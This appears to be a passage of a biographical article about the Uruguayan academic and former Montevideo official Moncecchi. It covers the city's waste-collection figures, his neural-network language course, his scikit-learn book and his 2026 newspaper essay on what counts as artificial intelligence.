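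The service was doing much worse on September 23, 2024, the date of Intendencia de Montevideo's *Informe diario de gestión División Limpieza* (2024):

| Days since last emptying | Containers | Share | Seven-day average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 6,205 | 53.3% | 66.2% |
| 2–3 | 3,075 | 26.4% | 17.8% |
| 3–4 | 1,578 | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| 4–5 | 394 | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| More than 5 | 386 | 3.3% | 3.9% |

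These two dates cannot establish a trend. The 2022 figure comes from a holiday period for which the city had prepared, and the 2024 figure from a Monday morning. But even the seven-day average for September 2024 is almost 30 points below the holiday figure, so the city did not maintain the holiday level in an ordinary week.

A shortage of drivers may have been one reason. According to the same report, on two shifts the day before, the city had 24 and 28 trucks available but only 21 and 23 drivers, and it used 20 trucks on each. If those shifts were typical, buying new trucks with the rejected loan would not have solved the problem without more staff.

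Complaints are a poor measure of cleanliness. WhatsApp requests rose 34%, from 599,062 in 2023 to 800,899 in 2024. The streets may have been dirtier, but the city was also promoting the service, and more people may have learned to use it. Requests in December 2024 were 32% lower than a year earlier, which might reflect cleaner streets or a less difficult holiday season. The channel continued after Moncecchi left, and the Intendencia de Montevideo (2025) was still reporting on it in September 2025.

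The next administration secured funding for a plan much like the one that had failed in 2022. The Frente Amplio put the approved funding at US$50 million, and the Intendencia de Montevideo's *Prioridades ciudadanas* includes ecocentres, composting, better sorting plants and a new fleet. Complaints have continued. In November 2026, Partido Nacional senator Martín Lema said that some containers had gone 111 days without being emptied, and Telenoche reported that Leonardo Herou, Moncecchi's successor, had acknowledged collection problems and promised to fix them.

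## Teaching and writing about machine learning and AI

Moncecchi kept teaching at InCo while he ran Montevideo's environmental department. He taught a course on neural networks for language with Luis Chiruzzo and Mathias Etcheverry, according to the slides from its first class, Grupo de PLN, InCo's *Redes Neuronales para Lenguaje Natural* (2023). Facultad de Ingeniería, Udelar's *Redes Neuronales para Lenguaje Natural* lists him as the course's leader in 2025, with Ignacio Sastre as his assistant. That year's course began on August 1, a few weeks after he most likely left the city government. For the 2026 edition he went back to teaching under Chiruzzo. The faculty's forms for both years give his rank as *profesor adjunto*, the third of Udelar's five grades, so the "associate professor" on his wiki page may be a loose translation.

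The course is for postgraduate students in computing or data science who already know programming, linear algebra and differential calculus. It takes about 150 hours, 40 of them in class. Half the mark comes from group laboratory work and half from an individual written exam, and students need at least 60% in each.

### From one neuron to a language model

The first topic is logistic regression, which is also the simplest artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

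y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The 2023 slides include the problem of deciding whether a tweet is a joke, which Moncecchi's group had worked on since 2016. Suppose x₁ is 1 if the tweet contains dialogue, x₂ is 1 if it links to a news story, the weights are 2 and −3, and b is −0.5. A tweet with dialogue and no link then scores σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and one with a link and no dialogue scores about 0.03. In practice, the weights are learned in training, which repeatedly uses calculus to find the small change to each weight that would reduce the error. Backpropagation does the same calculation for networks with several layers.

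Students then learn how to represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings. A program learns each word's embedding from the contexts the word appears in, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. Older networks process a sentence one word at a time and easily lose information from its beginning. Attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, lets a network use every word at once and give more weight to the relevant ones.

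The group's introductory course illustrates why this is useful with the sentence "I put the shirt in the washing machine and washed it", where grammar alone allows "it" to be the machine. *Introducción al Procesamiento de Lenguaje Natural*, by InCo's Grupo de PLN, explains that resolving this requires knowing that washing machines wash clothes. A network trained on enough text can learn to connect "it" with "shirt" without anyone writing a rule for it.

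This differs greatly from Moncecchi's thesis, which used handmade properties and rules. The 2023 slides cover the long-running debate over how much linguistics such programs need. They quote the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1969 called the probability of a sentence a useless notion, and the speech-recognition researcher Fred Jelinek, who joked that his results improved whenever a linguist left the team. The course's teachers mostly side with Jelinek and credit much of the field's recent progress to language modelling, which consists of calculating the probabilities that Chomsky dismissed.

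The 2025 syllabus ended with large language models such as GPT and T5. Facultad de Ingeniería, Udelar's *Redes Neuronales para Lenguaje Natural* (2026) adds a unit on ways to improve their results. It covers chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer; retrieval of documents for the model to use; and reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. To make room, the teachers merged the material on attention into the unit on older networks.

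The group's introductory course still covers linguistics. Aiala Rosá leads the course, and Moncecchi was not listed as a teacher in 2025 or 2026. Facultad de Ingeniería, Udelar's *Introducción al Procesamiento de Lenguaje Natural* (2025) includes Spanish grammar, word structure and syntactic analysis, and students need to know logic and formal languages beforehand. One of its teachers is Juan José Prada, probably the same Prada who managed smart-city technology for Montevideo.

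Outside the regular courses, Moncecchi and Sastre gave a three-hour class on December 9, 2025, on training large language models. The class was open to undergraduates and postgraduates and was part of the *Workshop* (2025) of Udelar's Facultad de Ingeniería. Gabriel Mordecki, whose thesis on clickbait Moncecchi had supervised, spoke there the next day about using these models to write spoilers.

### *Learning scikit-learn*

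Moncecchi wrote *Learning scikit-learn: Machine Learning in Python* with Raúl Garreta, a Uruguayan engineer who co-founded the software companies Tryolabs and MonkeyLearn. It came out in 2013, according to GeneXus's biography of Moncecchi. It is a short book about scikit-learn, a free Python library of machine learning methods, for programmers with no experience of machine learning. The reading list for the neural networks course includes a different book on scikit-learn, published in 2022.

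Garreta and Moncecchi teach each method through a small problem. Readers use support vector machines to recognise faces, naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent) to sort newsgroup posts by subject, and decision trees to predict who survived the *Titanic*. They also estimate house prices in Boston and group handwritten digits without labels. The last chapter covers how to choose which properties to give a program and which settings to use.

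The first example is the iris dataset, a standard teaching set of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements of each flower. The authors keep only the length and width of the sepal, the leaf-like part under the petals, so that they can plot every flower on a flat chart. Then they:

1. set aside a random quarter of the flowers, 38 of them, for the test;
2. rescale the measurements, using averages from the 112 training flowers only, so that nothing about the test flowers leaks into training;
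3. train a linear classifier, which draws straight lines between the species;
4. compare its predictions with the true species.

The classifier gets 82% of the training flowers right but only 68% of the test flowers. Here are the test results by species:

| True species | Test flowers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 8 | 8 |
| Versicolor | 11 | 3 |
| Virginica | 19 | 15 |

Setosa is easy to tell apart, while the other two species overlap. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap between training and test scores, because a few straight lines can't encode 112 individual flowers. Much of the gap probably comes from the random split, because setosa made up 37.5% of the training flowers and only 21% of the test flowers. The chapter then repeats the experiment with five different splits, and the scores run from 60% to 93%, with an average of 71%. This is perhaps the chapter's most useful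 result for a beginner, because someone who stopped after one lucky split would have thought the program was right 93% of the time.

Much of the code no longer runs as printed. It uses Python 2, which lost official support in 2020, and imports the function that splits the data from a module removed from the library in 2018. That function can now keep the species in the same proportions in both parts, which would have avoided the shortage of setosa. The classifier's default settings have also changed. In 2013 it made five passes through the training data. It now continues until it stops improving, up to 1,000 passes, so a reader who repairs the code may get different scores.

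The developers also removed the Boston house-price dataset in 2022, for ethical reasons. One column was calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each area, and the researchers who compiled the data had assumed that segregation affected prices. The book's publisher, Packt, reissued the text in 2017, before most of these changes, in a volume with two other scikit-learn books.

The procedure is still useful. Programmers still use scikit-learn for data in tables, and they still have to hold back test data and avoid relying on a single split. The chapter on sorting posts by subject is more dated, since language models can now do that too.

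### What counts as AI

On August 12, 2026, Moncecchi published *¿Qué es y qué no es la inteligencia artificial?* ("What is and what isn't artificial intelligence?") in the Uruguayan newspaper *la diaria*. Moncecchi (2026) complains that people now use the term "AI" for anything, including phone apps and things better described as "a computer program". He writes that it is fashionable to teach AI, add it to a start-up and offer degrees in it, and mockingly asks readers to imagine how boring a company must be if it admits to doing nothing with AI. His own course is named after its technique, neural networks, rather than AI.

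Companies have a reason to stretch the term, because it attracts money. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. One alleged fraud doesn't show how common such exaggeration is, and most loose use of the term is probably harmless marketing.

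Moncecchi thinks some of what is called artificial intelligence deserves the name. His example is machine translation, which he says people considered impossible until fairly recently and which now exists.

In 1954, researchers in the Georgetown experiment translated 60 Russian sentences into English with six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, and the prediction at the time was that machine translation would be solved within three years. The pessimism came later, in 1960, when the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that the pen is a child's playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. The example of the shirt and the washing machine presents the same difficulty.

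The second half of his claim is easier to check. For their introductory course, Grupo de PLN, InCo put one Spanish news story, about Italian clubs competing for the Uruguayan footballer Diego Forlán, through Google Translate in three different years:

| What the Spanish means | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcio (Italian football) | Calcium | Calcio | Calcio |
| The figure Inter has in mind | Inter manages figure | The amount handled by Inter | Inter's figure |
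| The club Moratti chairs will propose | the club president Massimo Moratti propose | the club chaired Massimo Moratti propose | the club chaired by Massimo Moratti will propose |
| The striker's release clause | the striker's release clause | the rescission clause of the scorer | the striker's termination clause |

Google switched from statistical methods to neural networks between the first two versions. By 2022 the grammar was right throughout, but only the 2013 version had the correct football term, "release clause".

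More recent evidence supports him for widely used languages. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who organise the field's main annual contest, chose difficult texts because easy ones no longer separated the best systems. But Spanish and English are among the most favourable pairs, because systems have enormous amounts of text to learn from. Guarani, which Moncecchi's colleagues work on, has far less, so whether machine translation is "a fact" depends partly on the language.

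### Turing and the human computer

Moncecchi begins his history of computing with *On Computable Numbers*, a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Mathematics is much older, he says, but this paper formally defined computation and, almost as a by-product, introduced the modern idea of a computer. He finds it interesting that Turing openly based his machine on a human computer, which then meant a person who did calculations for a living.

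Turing's argument depended on this detail. He wanted to know whether a fixed method could decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is provable. To show that no such method exists, he first had to define what a method is. So he considered what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The person looks at a few symbols, remembers the stage of the work, changes a symbol, and moves on to a nearby square. A machine can do each of these things.

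Adding one to a binary number, for example, takes two rules. The procedure starts at the right-hand digit. If the digit is 1, it changes to 0 and the procedure moves left. If the digit is 0 or blank, it changes to 1 and the procedure stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) by carrying, as in addition on paper.

The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same negative answer slightly earlier, using a different definition. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, was not convinced by Church's definition but accepted Turing's, largely because it analyzed what a person following rules can do. This analysis of the human computer was therefore the reason to believe that Turing's machine covered every possible calculation.

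Moncecchi thinks we can learn much about computer science's later path from its beginnings as an imitation of human activity. He then turns to the slightly shorter history of AI and takes another Turing paper, from 1950, as its landmark. He probably connects the two through imitation. In 1936 Turing imitated a person doing sums, and in 1950 he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. On this view, AI continues what computing was doing from the start. The 2023 slides for the neural networks course also include an earlier starting point, the model neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943.

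Some programs can now win Turing's game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction.
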